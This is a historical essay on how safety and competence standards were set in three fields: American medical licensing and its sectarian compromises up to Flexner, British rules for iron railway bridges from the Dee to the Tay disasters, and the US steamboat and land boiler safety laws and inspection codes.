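Frank Dent had practised in Newburg since 1876, which was too recent for the ten-year exemption. He had a diploma from an eclectic college in Cincinnati, but the local members of the state board sent it back because they did not consider the college reputable. Dent carried on practising without taking the examination. A jury convicted him, the judge fined him $50, and he appealed, arguing that the state had taken away his profession without due process of law.

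In 1889 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously against him. Justice Field accepted that a profession can be as valuable to its owner as property, but wrote that a state may demand qualifications if they are relevant to the work and attainable through reasonable study. He also argued that everyone may need a doctor but few people can judge a doctor's learning and skill, so they have to rely on a licence from someone who can. Judge Greene had assumed nearly the opposite in Bowman v. Woods, when he reasoned that a patient who hires a botanic has chosen botanic treatment.

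In Dent v. West Virginia, the justices did not have to decide whether eclectic medicine was any good. The statute treated the schools alike, but the word "reputable" let a board that disliked a school reject its colleges. Justice Field replied that courts could correct an unfair refusal, but that Dent could not complain of one because he had never taken the examination.

Mohr regards the decision as the legal foundation of the American medical profession, because it left doctors in other states free to press for similar laws. By 1901 every state and territory except Alaska and Oklahoma had an examining board. Such laws could also divide regulars. In 1891 a former pupil shot and killed George Baird, who had helped create the West Virginia board, after years of quarrelling over licences.

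### A common examination with one exception

Two influential regulars had meanwhile told their colleagues how to get such laws passed. James Hibbard wrote in the Association's journal in 1884 that therapeutics should stay out of the examination. He saw little risk in letting a doctor choose his own drugs if the doctor had mastered everything else, and he did not think any school could get the state to impose its drugs on the others. William Osler, then a professor at Johns Hopkins, told regulars in 1889 that if they wanted legislation, "we have got to ask for it together, not singly." The journal's editors, however, thought no one should be licensed without a good knowledge of regular therapeutics, which they said more than nine-tenths of medical men in Europe and America practised.

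The legislatures mostly sided with Osler. New York passed its examination law in 1890, and *Health Officers' Manual* prints it with amendments up to 1902. The law provided for three boards of seven examiners each, representing the regular, homeopathic and eclectic state societies. Each society nominated twice as many people as there were places, and the regents, who supervised the state's education system, chose among them. The regents also compiled the exam papers from lists of questions that the boards submitted. Every candidate got the same paper in anatomy, physiology and hygiene, chemistry, surgery, obstetrics, and pathology and diagnosis. The questions in therapeutics, practice and materia medica (the study of drugs and their properties) came only from the board that the candidate had chosen.

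Maryland had two boards, and a candidate could apply to either. The state's rule, which survives in *Article 43* of its code, shows how the compromise worked. Suppose that a regular and a homeopath both apply:

1. Each shows that he is over 21, of good character, and a graduate of an acceptable college. The regular's college has to meet a standard defined by the Association of American Medical Colleges, and the homeopath's a standard defined by a committee of the American Institute of Homeopathy, the homeopaths' national body.
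2. Each is examined by his chosen board in nine subjects: anatomy, physiology, medical chemistry, surgery, practice of medicine, materia medica, therapeutics, obstetrics and pathology.
3. The boards must require "the same standard of excellence" from all candidates.
4. In therapeutics and practice, however, the questions must be "in harmony with the tenets of the school selected by the candidate", and each board sets its own standard for the answers.
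5. The examiners vote yes or no on each subject and sign their votes on the back of the candidate's papers.

A homeopath and a regular physician should both lose marks if they give the wrong location for an artery. But if the examiners ask how to treat a fever, the homeopath can pass with an answer that would fail the regular physician.

The list of common subjects shows how far the schools had already converged. In 1848 the Iowa court had let a botanic defend his handling of a childbirth by citing his own school's teaching, but obstetrics was now a common subject in both New York and Maryland. Maryland also included materia medica among the common subjects, while New York did not.

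The common standard depended on who graded the exams. In New York, each board graded its own candidates' answers, even on the shared exam papers, so a lenient board could have passed people another would have failed. But the state filed the questions and answers in public records, where anyone could compare them. Maryland required equal standards but left each board to arrange its own examination.

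### The exempt subjects shrink

By 1900, less of medical practice depended on which school a doctor belonged to. Bacteriology and the new antitoxins gave doctors explanations and treatments that came from neither Hahnemann nor the old regulars. The American Institute of Homeopathy had voted in 1882 to stop confining its members to the principle that like cures like. According to Haller, purists complained that only the word on the letterhead distinguished a homeopathic college from a regular one. In 1893 the dean of the homeopathic college at the University of Michigan proposed uniting it with the university's regular medical school.

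The Association relaxed its boycott in 1903 by replacing the old code with advisory principles that gave members more freedom to consult. It urged doctors with differing views to join its societies, but declared it dishonourable for doctors to describe their practice as based on "an exclusive dogma or a sectarian system of medicine". In effect, a homeopath could join if he called himself simply an M.D., because the restriction concerned how he described his practice more than what he prescribed. A homeopathic journal found the principles "discordant", and local societies applied them with varying enthusiasm.

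Then regulars proposed to drop therapeutics and materia medica from state examinations. The Homeopathic Medical Society of the State of New York (1908) protested. In Texas thirty years earlier, leaving therapeutics out had protected the irregulars from hostile examiners, but the New York homeopaths wanted both subjects kept because students neglect subjects they won't be examined on, and because these two were "the points upon which Homeopathy depends for its advantage over other systems". An eclectic journal that reprinted the resolution pointed out that dropping drug treatment from the examinations would also remove a reason for each school to demand its own examiners.

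### The Flexner report

In 1910 Abraham Flexner published his Carnegie Foundation survey of all 155 medical schools in the United States and Canada. He criticized schools of every kind harshly. Of the fifteen homeopathic schools, he thought six were "utterly hopeless" and found serious scientific work only at Boston University. He thought none of the eight eclectic schools were worth saving, and complained that they boasted of laboratories because it paid them to.

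Flexner objected to having rival schools of medicine at all, and he did not side with the regulars in their old dispute with the homeopaths. "Allopathy was just as sectarian as homeopathy," he wrote, and before medicine had a scientific basis, one preconception was as good as another. He argued that a teacher could either put every claim to the same tests or start from a dogma and refuse to question it. A college that taught laboratory science in the first two years and Hahnemann's principles in the last two was trying to do both.

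Haller's figures show how quickly the irregular colleges shrank:

| | Students | Graduates per year |
|---|---|---|
| Homeopathic colleges, 1900 | 1,909 | 420 |
| Homeopathic colleges, 1914 | 794 | 154 |
| Eclectic colleges, 1901 | 1,014 | 221 |
| Eclectic colleges, 1914 | 270 | 70 |

Flexner cannot have caused all of the decline in homeopathic colleges. Their number had already fallen from 22 in 1900 to 15 by the time he surveyed them. State boards were already asking colleges for more laboratories and longer courses, and students' fees no longer covered the cost. But ten of those 15 colleges closed or merged within a decade of his report.

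Practising homeopaths moved more slowly. Haller searched the medical directories of Rochester, New York, for "crossovers", doctors with ties to both sides, and found 7 in 1913 and 57 in 1920. He concludes that the Flexner report and the First World War, not the 1903 principles, persuaded homeopaths to join regular societies. The timing supports him, but his data cover only one city, and his crossovers include some regulars who worked at homeopathic hospitals. The number of homeopaths listed in Rochester rose from 79 to 88 over the same years, so they were joining regular societies while still being listed as homeopaths.

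### Was licensing a cartel?

Laboratory science explains part of the decline. Shared schooling explains another part, since students who had learned the same sciences for the same examinations had less reason to call themselves anything but doctors. Hamowy offers a less flattering explanation, arguing that organised doctors used licensing to act as a cartel, limiting supply and keeping prices up.

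Some doctors' own statements suggest that they supported licensing to protect their incomes. A committee at the Association's founding meeting complained that there was a doctor for every 500 inhabitants and that irregulars "swarm like locusts". Stanford Chaillé, a professor in Louisiana, wrote that higher educational requirements would mean "fewer doctors and larger profits for the diminished number". A Michigan doctor calculated that Illinois's law had "saved" $67.5 million in nine years, by counting $2,500 a year for each of 3,000 competitors it had kept out. In 1898 New York doctors opposed free vaccination and free diphtheria antitoxin because these would reduce young doctors' incomes.

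The laws also look odd as safety measures. Most exempted doctors who were already practicing, though a legislature worried about untrained doctors should have examined them too. The exemption kept established doctors from opposing the laws and put the whole burden on newcomers. Prosecutors often would not act against an unlicensed healer when the only complaint came from a competing doctor.

On this view, the college requirements did the most damage. An examination alone could not limit the number of doctors, because new colleges could open and prepare students for it. Once a state also required a diploma and let its board decide which colleges counted, the board could cut the supply of doctors without failing any candidates. It could do this without mentioning homeopathy in its rules. Flexner found that only three of the fifteen homeopathic colleges had adequate funding, so a rule requiring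 expensive laboratories would close most of the others.

The supply of doctors hardly fell while most of these laws were being passed, which is the main difficulty with Hamowy's case. His own figures show 163 doctors per 100,000 people in 1880 and 157 in 1900. Minnesota boasted that its number of doctors fell by about 40 per cent under its strict law, but doctors who left one state could set up in another, and Oregon adopted its own law partly because so many had arrived there. Sandvick adds that pass rates of 80 to 90 per cent were common. Boards that wanted fewer doctors could have set harder exams. Hamowy replies that doctors did not yet have the power they needed, since only fifteen states could reject substandard colleges by 1900. By 1923 the country's medical schools were producing 60 per cent as many new doctors as in 1904. His case is therefore much stronger for the early twentieth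 century than for the bargains of the 1870s and 1880s, though better teaching would also have reduced the number of graduates, at least for a time.

Sandvick also replies that regulars, homeopaths and eclectics ran the boards together and prosecuted people outside all three groups, such as magnetic healers, travelling medicine-sellers and midwives. This counts against the idea that regulars used licensing to destroy the homeopaths. It is weaker evidence against the idea that the boards were a cartel, because the three groups could have formed one together.

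The treatment of midwives is the most troubling evidence. Illinois had licensed more than a thousand of them by 1895, but they had no seat on the state's board, which then restricted them to natural labour and forbade them to use drugs or instruments. Massachusetts had no midwife's licence. Its courts convicted a midwife named Hanna Porn, who kept delivering babies and was tried nine more times before she died in 1913. Osteopaths, who treated disease by manipulating the body, were prosecuted too, but they had a professional association, lobbied, and won licences of their own in several states. They did so without anyone having compared their results with the midwives'.

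Homeopaths also had associations, and in Maryland they kept their legal protection. *Article 43* of the state's code, in an edition from after 1924, still guaranteed each licensing candidate therapeutics questions in harmony with his chosen school, although only two homeopathic colleges were left in the country by 1923.

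## How Britain set safety rules for iron railway bridges

On the evening of 24 May 1847, a girder of the railway bridge over the River Dee at Chester broke and a passenger train fell into the river, killing five people and injuring nine. A government inspector had passed the bridge seven months earlier, and its designer, Robert Stephenson, was among the best-known engineers in Britain. Bridge engineers disagreed about how much load their girders could carry. They could not set that question aside, as American medical examiners later did with drug treatment by leaving it out of their common exam papers.

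### Why the girder broke

Railways needed a great many level bridges. Pole, in *Life of Robert Stephenson*, gives Stephenson's estimate that the United Kingdom had built at least 25,000 by 1856. An iron arch took up headroom and a suspension bridge swayed too much, so engineers went back to the straight beam. A load squeezes the top of a beam and stretches the bottom. Cast iron resists squeezing well but stretching badly, and it bends little before it snaps. Wrought iron is tougher, but manufacturers could not yet make pieces of it as large as those they could cast.

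Stephenson's design combined cast and wrought iron. Each girder crossed a clear span of 98 feet and consisted of three iron castings bolted end to end, with wrought-iron tie bars that were supposed to help support the middle. Engineers had used such "trussed" girders since 1831.

Stephenson thought that an engine or carriage had left the rails and struck the girder sideways. Captain Simmons, a 26-year-old army engineer who had just joined the railway inspectorate, investigated with James Walker, a former president of the Institution of Civil Engineers. They measured how the surviving girders bent under standing and moving loads, and concluded that the tie bars were nearly useless and the castings too weak without them. They thought that repeated loads close to the breaking weight had gradually weakened the iron, and that the railway had recently added to the load by spreading extra stone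 on the deck. Three other prominent engineers agreed with Stephenson that the girder was strong enough, but the coroner's jury believed Simmons and Walker.

General Pasley, the inspector who had passed the bridge, explained that he had compared it with a similar one at York, which was still standing. Nobody had told him that Stephenson had already replaced a cracked girder on the Dee bridge. A month before the accident, the Institution had discussed a trussed beam that failed in a Manchester mill. One engineer said the ties had weakened the casting, Stephenson and others said the builders had put the ties in the wrong position, and Pasley, an authority on cement, blamed the mortar in the walls.

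According to Hansard, the official record of debates, the railway commissioner Strutt told Parliament in June that engineers had enough experience of cast iron under steady pressure, but not under heavy weights passing at speed. A commission would run experiments. In the meantime, he had asked every railway company to take precautions that didn't require knowing why the Dee girder had broken. They were to list their cast-iron bridges, prop up any that seemed doubtful, and run trains over them slowly.

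### What the royal commission found

The government appointed the commission in August 1847, and two army engineers, Henry James and Douglas Galton, carried out its main experiments at Portsmouth dockyard. To study moving loads, they ran a weighted carriage over cast-iron bars about 400 times. At high speeds the bars sometimes bent three times as far as under the same weight at rest. But the commissioners found a far smaller effect when they tested real bridges at Ewell and Godstone. They consulted the Cambridge mathematician George Stokes but still could not fully explain the difference. They decided that engineers could ignore the effect in large bridges but should allow for it in spans under 40 feet.

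To study repeated loads, James and Galton used a steam-driven cam that pushed a bar down and let it spring back, thousands of times. The bridge builder William Fairbairn summarised their results in his paper *Experiments to Determine the Effect of Impact, Vibratory Action, and Long-Continued Changes* (1864). The cam bent some bars as far as a third of their breaking weight would bend them. Most of these survived 10,000 pushes and then proved as strong as new ones, though one that stayed on the machine broke after 51,538. At half the breaking weight, with a sudden release after each push, three bars broke after 490, 617 and 900 pushes, and a line with a hundred trains a day would reach 900 crossings in nine days.

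Engineers had usually loaded cast iron to no more than a quarter of its breaking weight. In its 1849 report, the commission recommended no more than a sixth. The bending tests alone pointed to a limit below a third, so the rest of the margin had to cover any other effects a train might have on a bridge. James had also found that large castings were weaker than calculations predicted, because their centres were soft, and the commission advised engineers to cast their test bars as thick as the real girder.

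The commission did much less to establish which girder designs were sound. Apart from a few preliminary tests, it relied on the opinions of practising engineers about the trussed girder, the type that had failed at Chester. It accepted that design with a caution, and offered no opinion on the new wrought-iron tubes that Stephenson was already building.

### Brunel's objection

The commission had also asked Isambard Kingdom Brunel, engineer of the Great Western Railway, for his views. He replied in March 1848 that he was sorry it had asked. His son recorded that Brunel called it "The Commission for Stopping Further Improvements in Bridge Building".

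Brunel argued that a competent engineer could find out for himself anything a commission could learn. He also expected the commission to collect many hasty opinions and, by publishing them, give them the same authority as the good ones. Once it turned them into conditions for engineers to observe, he argued, it would be "registering as law the prejudices or errors of today."

Brunel thought such rules would do harm even if nobody enforced them strictly. Leading engineers were too busy to keep arguing for exceptions, so they would give up trying to improve on the rules. Bad engineers could make terrible mistakes and defend themselves by saying they had followed the rules. Engineers in 1848 considered cast iron treacherous, but someone might learn to cast it in large, sound, uniform pieces, and a rule against it would then be wrong. The commissioners could not know which improvements they were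 ruling out. Brunel preferred to rely on competition between engineers and on public opinion, which he believed had already put English and American engineering ahead.

Brunel avoided cast iron whenever he could, so he was not arguing to protect a favourite material. When he had to use it, he chose the mixture and supervised the casting himself. This weakens his argument a little, because he could not have supervised every foundry in a country that needed 25,000 bridges.

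### The factor of safety

The commission's sixth is an example of a factor of safety, which is the load a structure can bear divided by the load it is allowed to carry. Boiler makers came to use the same ratio for steam pressure.

A wrought-iron beam that Fairbairn built for a test in 1860 shows how it works. The beam spanned 240 inches (*l*) and was 16 inches deep (*d*), with 2.4 square inches of iron in its bottom flange (*a*). From tests on a large model tube, Fairbairn had derived a constant, *c* = 80, for calculating the weight at mid-span that would break a beam of this kind:

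W = adc / l = (2.4 × 16 × 80) / 240 = 12.8 tons.

The beam may carry about 2.1 tons (12.8 / 6) with a factor of 6, or 3.2 tons with a factor of 4.

Now suppose a moving train strains the beam twice as much as a standing one, and hidden flaws have reduced the beam's strength by a third. A beam designed with a factor of 6 then has a true margin of 6 × ⅔ ÷ 2 = 2, so it holds. A beam designed with a factor of 3 is exactly at its breaking point. An engineer who worries mainly about flaws and one who worries mainly about speed can both accept the factor of 6 without persuading each other, and before anyone has a theory of these effects.

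Engineers still argued about how large the factor of safety should be. According to Fairbairn, the designers of the great tubular bridges in Wales first aimed for a breaking weight of six times the heaviest load, then raised the figure to eight. After some badly made wrought-iron bridges failed, many engineers wanted eight or even ten. Fairbairn believed that Brunel was prepared to load a bridge to a third or two-fifths of its breaking weight, which is a factor of 3 or 2.5.

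The real safety margin can also be smaller than the calculated one. If an engineer counts on tie bars that do nothing, as Simmons and Walker thought Stephenson had, he overestimates the breaking load. A generous factor on the weight of trains does little to protect a bridge against wind from the side. Engineers can't simply make the factor enormous, because, as Fairbairn pointed out, every ton of unnecessary iron is a permanent load on the bridge.

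### Five tons per square inch

The commission's one-sixth rule caused confusion almost at once. In December 1849 Simmons inspected a new wrought-iron bridge over the Trent at Torksey and refused to recommend opening it. Its designer, John Fowler, accused him of applying the rule, and the commission's chairman confirmed that it was meant only for cast iron. Simmons denied using it. The real difficulty was that Fowler's girders ran unbroken across the middle pier, which made them stronger than two separate spans, and Fowler had mentioned this to Simmons only in passing.

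Inspectors had little legal power, but they could get an opening postponed for a month at a time. The Torksey bridge's opening was delayed for four months. To settle the matter, Simmons proposed limiting the stress on the iron to five tons per square inch. Model experiments showed that the bridge met this limit, full-scale tests satisfied Simmons, and trains began to cross in April 1850.

The Board of Trade, the ministry responsible for railways, put the five-ton limit into its printed requirements in 1859. Fairbairn asked where the limit came from and received only a restatement of the rule. He also complained that nobody had said whether it included the weight of the bridge. *Working Stresses*, a later builders' handbook, includes that weight in its wording of the rule and adds that the rule influenced other structures. By Fairbairn's formula, his beam would break at a stress of 20 tons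 per square inch, so the Board's limit amounted to a safety factor of 4.

In 1859 an inspector disagreed with Fairbairn about how to apply the limit to a bridge that Fairbairn's firm was building. Fairbairn strengthened the bridge and offered to test the rule if the government helped to pay. From 1860 to 1862, a water wheel lifted a weight off his beam and lowered it again seven or eight times a minute, day and night. These were the main stages:

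| Load (tons) | Share of breaking weight | Stress (tons per sq. in.) | Times applied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.96 | 1/4 | 4.62 | 596,790 | No visible change |
| 3.50 | 2/7 | 5.46 | 403,210 | No apparent injury |
| 4.68 | 2/5 | 7.31 | 5,175 | Broke |
| 2.96 (after repair) | 1/4 | 4.62 | 3,124,100 | Almost no change |
| 4.00 | 1/3 | 6.25 | 313,000 | Broke |

Fairbairn concluded that five tons was "an ample standard of strength". His figures suggest that the margin was smaller than the factor of 4 implies. Under repeated loading, the beam broke at 6.25 tons per square inch, only 1.25 times the limit. That ratio may be too pessimistic, because the beam had already been broken and repaired, and had since carried over three million loads. But Fairbairn was too optimistic about how long a bridge would last. He wrote that one loaded to a quarter of its strength would last 328 years at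 a hundred crossings a day, which assumed twelve million crossings. He ran only 3.1 million at that load after the repair, equivalent to about 86 years.

The Board was slower to set a limit for steel. In 1865 the engineer John Hawkshaw wanted to use steel to build a lighter railway bridge at Charing Cross, but the Board refused to let him stress it more than wrought iron, saying it did not know the material well enough. A committee of engineers then ran its own tests, quarrelled with the laboratory and published results that the technical press attacked. The Board did not adopt a limit for steel until 1878, when it chose 6½ tons. *Bearing Strength*, from the same handbook, quotes another engineer's recommendation of 8 tons for mild steel plates, about a quarter of their strength, so the Board's limit implied a safety factor of nearly 5.

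### The Tay Bridge and the wind

On 28 December 1879, the central spans of the Tay Bridge, near Dundee, fell in a gale with a train on them. Everyone aboard died, at least 59 people and perhaps as many as 75. The bridge was about two miles long and had carried passengers for just over a year and a half. Major-General Hutchinson had inspected it over three days in February 1878 and had written that he would like to return to watch a train cross in a high wind, but he fell ill and never did.

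Ten years earlier, in October 1869, the designer, Thomas Bouch, had asked William Yolland, the chief inspector of railways, whether it was necessary to allow for wind on open lattice girders spanning less than 200 feet. In his letter, printed in *Court of Inquiry Findings*, Bouch wrote that he thought not, but wished to act "in accordance with the views of the Board of Trade." Yolland replied three days later that the Board did not take wind into account for such girders. Bouch later lengthened the high spans to as much as 245 feet, beyond the 200 feet that Yolland's answer covered.

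Engineers disagreed on how much wind pressure to allow for on a bridge. The French allowed for 55 pounds per square foot and the Americans generally for 50, while a British authority had suggested 25 in 1873. Bouch said after the accident that he had used 20, though *Tom Martin's Tay Bridge Disaster Web Pages* gives 10. Hutchinson testified that in his experience nobody took wind into account for bridges of this type.

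The three members of the inquiry attributed the collapse to the cross-bracing of the piers and its fastenings, which were too weak for the gale. The Spectator's *The Tay Bridge Reports* (1880) explained that they wrote two reports because they agreed about the causes but not about which facts the report ought to mention. The chairman, Rothery, a lawyer, called the bridge "badly designed, badly constructed and badly maintained" and held Bouch mainly responsible. The two engineers, one of whom was Yolland, declined to assign blame.

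Bouch's low figure for wind was a serious mistake, but poor ironwork had probably used up the safety margin that might have covered it. The Engineer's *January 1880 the aftermath of the Tay Bridge disaster* puts the strongest gusts at about 80 miles an hour by modern estimates. *A Treatise On The Principles and Practice Of Dock Engineering* gives two formulas for converting wind speed to pressure. For such a gust, the first, from 1759, gives about 31 pounds per square foot, and a later one, based on better experiments, gives about 19. A sound bridge designed for even 10 pounds, with the usual safety factor of 4, should on paper have survived either pressure. That agrees with the inquiry's view that properly built and maintained bracing might have stood, though with less margin than usual. *Forensic engineering* (Lewis and Reynolds, 2002) re-examined the photographs and testimony and confirmed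 the original conclusions.

The inquiry recommended a rule for wind, and in 1880 the Board appointed a committee whose members included Yolland, Hawkshaw and Stokes. The committee collected records from observatories, asked railway companies how strong a wind had overturned carriages, and looked at French practice. It settled on a wind pressure of 56 pounds per square foot. The dock treatise dates this limit to 1880, but that must be too early, because according to Hansard the minister told the Commons in June 1881 that the committee had not yet reported. The treatise also calls the figure "undoubtedly excessive". It corresponds to a wind of 107 miles an hour by the old formula and 137 by the newer one. The committee could set a safe number without knowing which formula was right, but builders had to pay for any extra strength that number required.

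### How far Brunel was right

Some of what Brunel feared did happen. The Board held back structural steel for thirteen years while the Dutch were already using it in railway bridges, although British engineers' own botched tests were partly to blame. Yolland's letter fits Brunel's warning even more closely. It gave Bouch an official reason to stop thinking about wind on his original spans, even though Yolland's office had no data on the subject.

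But bridge design kept improving. By 1864 Fairbairn counted thousands of wrought-iron bridges, including tubes, plate girders and lattices. Engineers were free to choose among these designs because the five-ton limit restricted the stress on the iron without prescribing the girder's shape. Fairbairn disliked this freedom, since a badly proportioned girder could fail well before its iron reached full strength, but it answered much of Brunel's objection. Inspectors could also make exceptions. When Fowler and Benjamin Baker designed the Forth Bridge, an 1881 committee made up of railway inspectors advised the Board not to insist on its limit for steel.

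Competition, which Brunel trusted more than rules, did not ensure safe bridges on its own. Fairbairn described contractors who bid by weight and used bad iron, and bridges close to collapse under little more than twice their permanent load. Brunel's margins also look thin. Fairbairn's test beam broke at both of the load levels he attributed to Brunel, after 313,000 loadings at a third of its strength and after only 5,175 at two-fifths. This was a single beam of middling iron, but 5,175 loadings is less than two months' traffic at a hundred trains a day.

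The rules did more harm where they were too lax. The commission had raised the safety margin for cast iron without condemning the girders already in use, and railway companies kept many of them for decades. One broke at Wootton in 1861 and killed two men. Another broke under a Brighton express at Norwood Junction in 1891, more than forty years after the commission reported.

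## How steam boilers got a common safety code

Engineers who worked with steam boilers did not all agree on why boilers exploded, whereas British bridge engineers agreed that a girder breaks when the load exceeds its strength and argued only about how much load it could carry. A boiler could run for years without trouble and then explode with enough force to demolish a building, and many boiler engineers doubted that ordinary steam pressure could do so much damage.

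### Why people thought boilers exploded

Marten reviewed theories of why boilers exploded at a meeting of British engineers in 1866, in *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions*. Makers had built the earliest boilers of copper or cast iron, some with wooden tops, and when one burst, people blamed only its weakness. Later boilers were stronger and ran at higher pressures, so they did far more damage when they failed. People began to suspect that something besides pressure was causing the explosions.

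Several of the theories started from low water. Water carries heat away from a boiler's plates, so if the level drops too far, the fire overheats the bare metal. Some engineers thought the danger was that overheated iron is weak. Others thought the steam became so hot that any water reaching it would flash into more steam all at once. A third theory was that red-hot iron split water into hydrogen and oxygen, which then exploded. Some people blamed electricity. *Boiler Explosions*, an online collection of old heating articles, lists an 1872 magazine piece that attacked the theory of "explosive electricity".

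Marten thought that pressure was enough to explain boiler explosions. The water in a working boiler is hotter than its normal boiling point, and only the pressure keeps it liquid. When a plate tears, the pressure drops and water throughout the boiler begins turning to steam, which causes the rest of the destruction. People who examined the wreck could easily mistake something that happened after the first tear for the cause of the tear.

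### The Franklin Institute's experiments

In February 1830 a boiler on the steamboat *Helen McGregor* burst at Memphis and killed perhaps sixty people. Congress asked the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, to find out how to prevent such accidents. The Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applying science to the mechanical trades, was already studying the problem, but it had no money for experiments and planned to send out questionnaires. Ingham read about this in a newspaper and offered to pay for experiments. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, the first estimate of their cost was about $1,500, and this was the first time the federal government had funded private research.

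Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor of natural philosophy, supervised the work. His team built a small boiler out of a glass cylinder with brass ends, so that they could see the water inside, and a larger iron one set in a brick furnace. They fitted both with thermometers and gauges and tested the theories in turn:

- To test the flashing theory, they injected water into a boiler full of very hot steam. The pressure fell, and the more water they added, the further it fell.
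- They found that water did not break down into hydrogen and oxygen inside a boiler. Red-hot iron can release hydrogen from water, but the iron takes up the oxygen, which leaves the hydrogen nothing to burn with.
- Steamboat men in the West believed that only a sudden jump in pressure could cause an explosion. The team took boilers to an abandoned quarry and raised the pressure gradually, and the explosions were just as violent.
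- They found that repeated heating and cooling weakened metal that water did not cover. Low water was therefore dangerous, but for the least exotic of the proposed reasons.

They also tested a safety device that French law required on steamboats, a piece of alloy that melted when the boiler got too hot. Steam pressure could squeeze some of the ingredients out of the alloy, which changed its melting point, so Bache suggested enclosing it in a metal tube. A second group, under the chemist Walter Johnson, measured how heat affected the strength of iron, steel and copper. The Institute submitted its reports in 1836 and 1837.

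Few people who ran boilers read the Institute's study. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, report that the Institute printed only 500 separate copies. Confusion about the causes of explosions continued until at least 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents published long extracts from the study in a report with a print run of 10,000. Even in 1866, according to Marten, a jury in Leicester blamed an explosion on gas, though the real cause seemed to be a shell weakened by the manhole.

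### The steamboat laws

People had been proposing safety rules without waiting for a theory of why boilers exploded. In 1817 a panel advising Philadelphia's city council could not decide on the cause, but it still recommended that every steamboat have two safety valves, one of them locked to prevent tampering, and that someone test the boilers as gunmakers tested barrels. The state legislature ignored the advice. A British parliamentary committee recommended much the same that year.

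Congress passed the first federal safety regulation after the steamboat *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati in April 1838, killing at least 150 people. The law required boiler inspections twice a year but did not specify what inspectors should check. Inspectors' only pay for this work was a five-dollar fee from the boat's owner for each inspection, and many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent.

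The 1838 law also made an explosion *prima facie* evidence of negligence, so a court would presume the owner had been careless unless he showed otherwise. In principle, victims no longer had to prove what had gone wrong inside a destroyed boiler, which had been their hardest problem. But few victims sued, partly because many owners couldn't pay damages.

A second law, in 1852, was much more specific. It capped working pressure at 110 pounds per square inch and required a yearly test at one and a half times the working pressure, so a boiler working at the cap had to withstand 165. Inspectors tested with water because a weak boiler full of cold water leaks or splits but does not explode. The law also required a locked safety valve, an adequate supply of feed water and iron plates stamped with their quality. Inspectors now worked for a federal service and could license engineers. At the owners'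 request, Congress dropped the presumption of negligence.

An engineer could support nearly all of this whichever theory he held. Those who worried about weak plates, flashing steam or explosive gas all wanted water over the plates at all times. But they would have disagreed about what to do if the water was already low, because someone who believed in flashing would have thought that pumping more in was the worst thing to do. Particular devices also caused disputes. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes one over a patent "safety guard" that the Treasury Department introduced under the 1852 law.

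Langlois and colleagues estimated how many people travelled on the western rivers and how far, which lets us compare the periods before and after each law. These totals come from their yearly figures, and they count crew as well as passengers:

| Years | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1831–1838 | 63 | 735 | 21 | 246 |
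| 1839–1852 | 151 | 1,557 | 9 | 92 |
| 1853–1860 | 47 | 578 | 2.3 | 28 |

River travel was becoming safer well before Congress acted, from a rate of about 80 explosions per billion person-miles in 1825. But traffic grew so fast that annual deaths rose until 1852, and the public saw those deaths. Langlois and colleagues' statistical analysis found no effect from the 1838 law and a large one from the 1852 law. Their projections imply that if the earlier trend had continued, there would have been about 130 explosions from 1853 to 1860 instead of 47. The gap narrowed from more than fourfold in 1853 to less than twofold in 1860, so the law may partly have brought forward an improvement that was coming anyway.

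Boiler equipment also improved around the time of the 1852 law. Most explosions happened at or near a dock, because the pumps that fed the boilers ran off the main shaft and stopped when the boat did. Just before 1852, many boats installed a separate "doctor" pump that kept running at the dock. Glass water gauges and wrought-iron boiler ends became common around then too. Comparing the years before and after 1852 cannot fully separate the effects of these improvements from those of the law, though Langlois and colleagues think the water-pressure tests deserve much of the credit.

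### Insurers who inspected

The federal laws did not cover boilers on land, which by 1869 outnumbered those on water by hundreds to one. That year, the Scientific American editorial *Boiler Explosions* called for compulsory inspection of land boilers and declined to discuss "the much-discussed topic of the ultimate causes". Its writer thought most explosions came from neglect that any competent person could see, such as a stuck valve, a clumsy patch or a missing stay (a rod that braces the plates).

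British records pointed the same way. Marten had collected 1,046 explosions, which had killed 4,076 people, and he could suggest a cause for 649 of them:

| Cause | Explosions |
|---|---|
| Wear or corrosion | 145 |
| Excess pressure, often from a wedged or overloaded safety valve | 137 |
| Faulty construction or neglected repairs | 125 |
| Collapse of internal tubes, usually too weak | 119 |
| Low water, scale on the plates or bad setting | 114 |
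| Outside causes, such as lightning or fire | 9 |

Marten warned that many of these attributions were probably wrong. He was also chief engineer of a company that inspected and insured boilers, so he had a reason to favour causes that inspection could catch. Still, an inspector can find a corroded plate or a wedged valve without knowing exactly how it would lead to an explosion.

British engineers had already set up several private associations to inspect boilers when the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in the United States in 1866. A year earlier, boilers on the steamboat *Sultana* had exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than 1,500 people. Hartford inspected the boilers it insured and had to pay when one burst, so it had a direct interest in finding faults first. To do that, it needed to know only which faults tended to come before explosions. By January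 1888, according to the handbook *Steam*, its inspectors had carried out 799,582 inspections and found 522,873 defects, about two for every three inspections.

Hartford drew up standards for building boilers in 1888. The American Boiler Manufacturers Association adopted them the next year as its uniform specifications, according to Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*. The manufacturers therefore had a common written standard a quarter century before the national code, though no state had to enforce it.

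### The Brockton explosion

On the morning of 20 March 1905, a boiler exploded at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. It brought down a wing of the building where about 200 people were working, and fire trapped many of them in the wreckage. Fifty-eight people died and 117 were injured, according to *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905). The article appeared in The Locomotive, the journal of the boiler's insurer, the Hartford company.

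One of its inspectors had examined the boiler less than three months earlier, on 28 December, and pronounced it perfectly safe. The factory did not use it again until the day before the explosion. Low water was the usual suspected cause of boiler explosions, but Massachusetts law required a plug that would melt if the water fell too far, and investigators found the plug intact.

The likely cause was a crack in a lap joint, where the edge of one plate overlaps the next and is riveted to it. Such a crack starts on the inner face of the overlap, where nobody can see it, and can run deep along the joint before it breaks through. Hartford had an interest in calling the crack undetectable, but at the inquest two state inspectors and three from insurance companies agreed that no known test would reveal one. The district attorney found nobody criminally responsible, but said the person morally responsible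 was "the man who devised this particular type of boiler."

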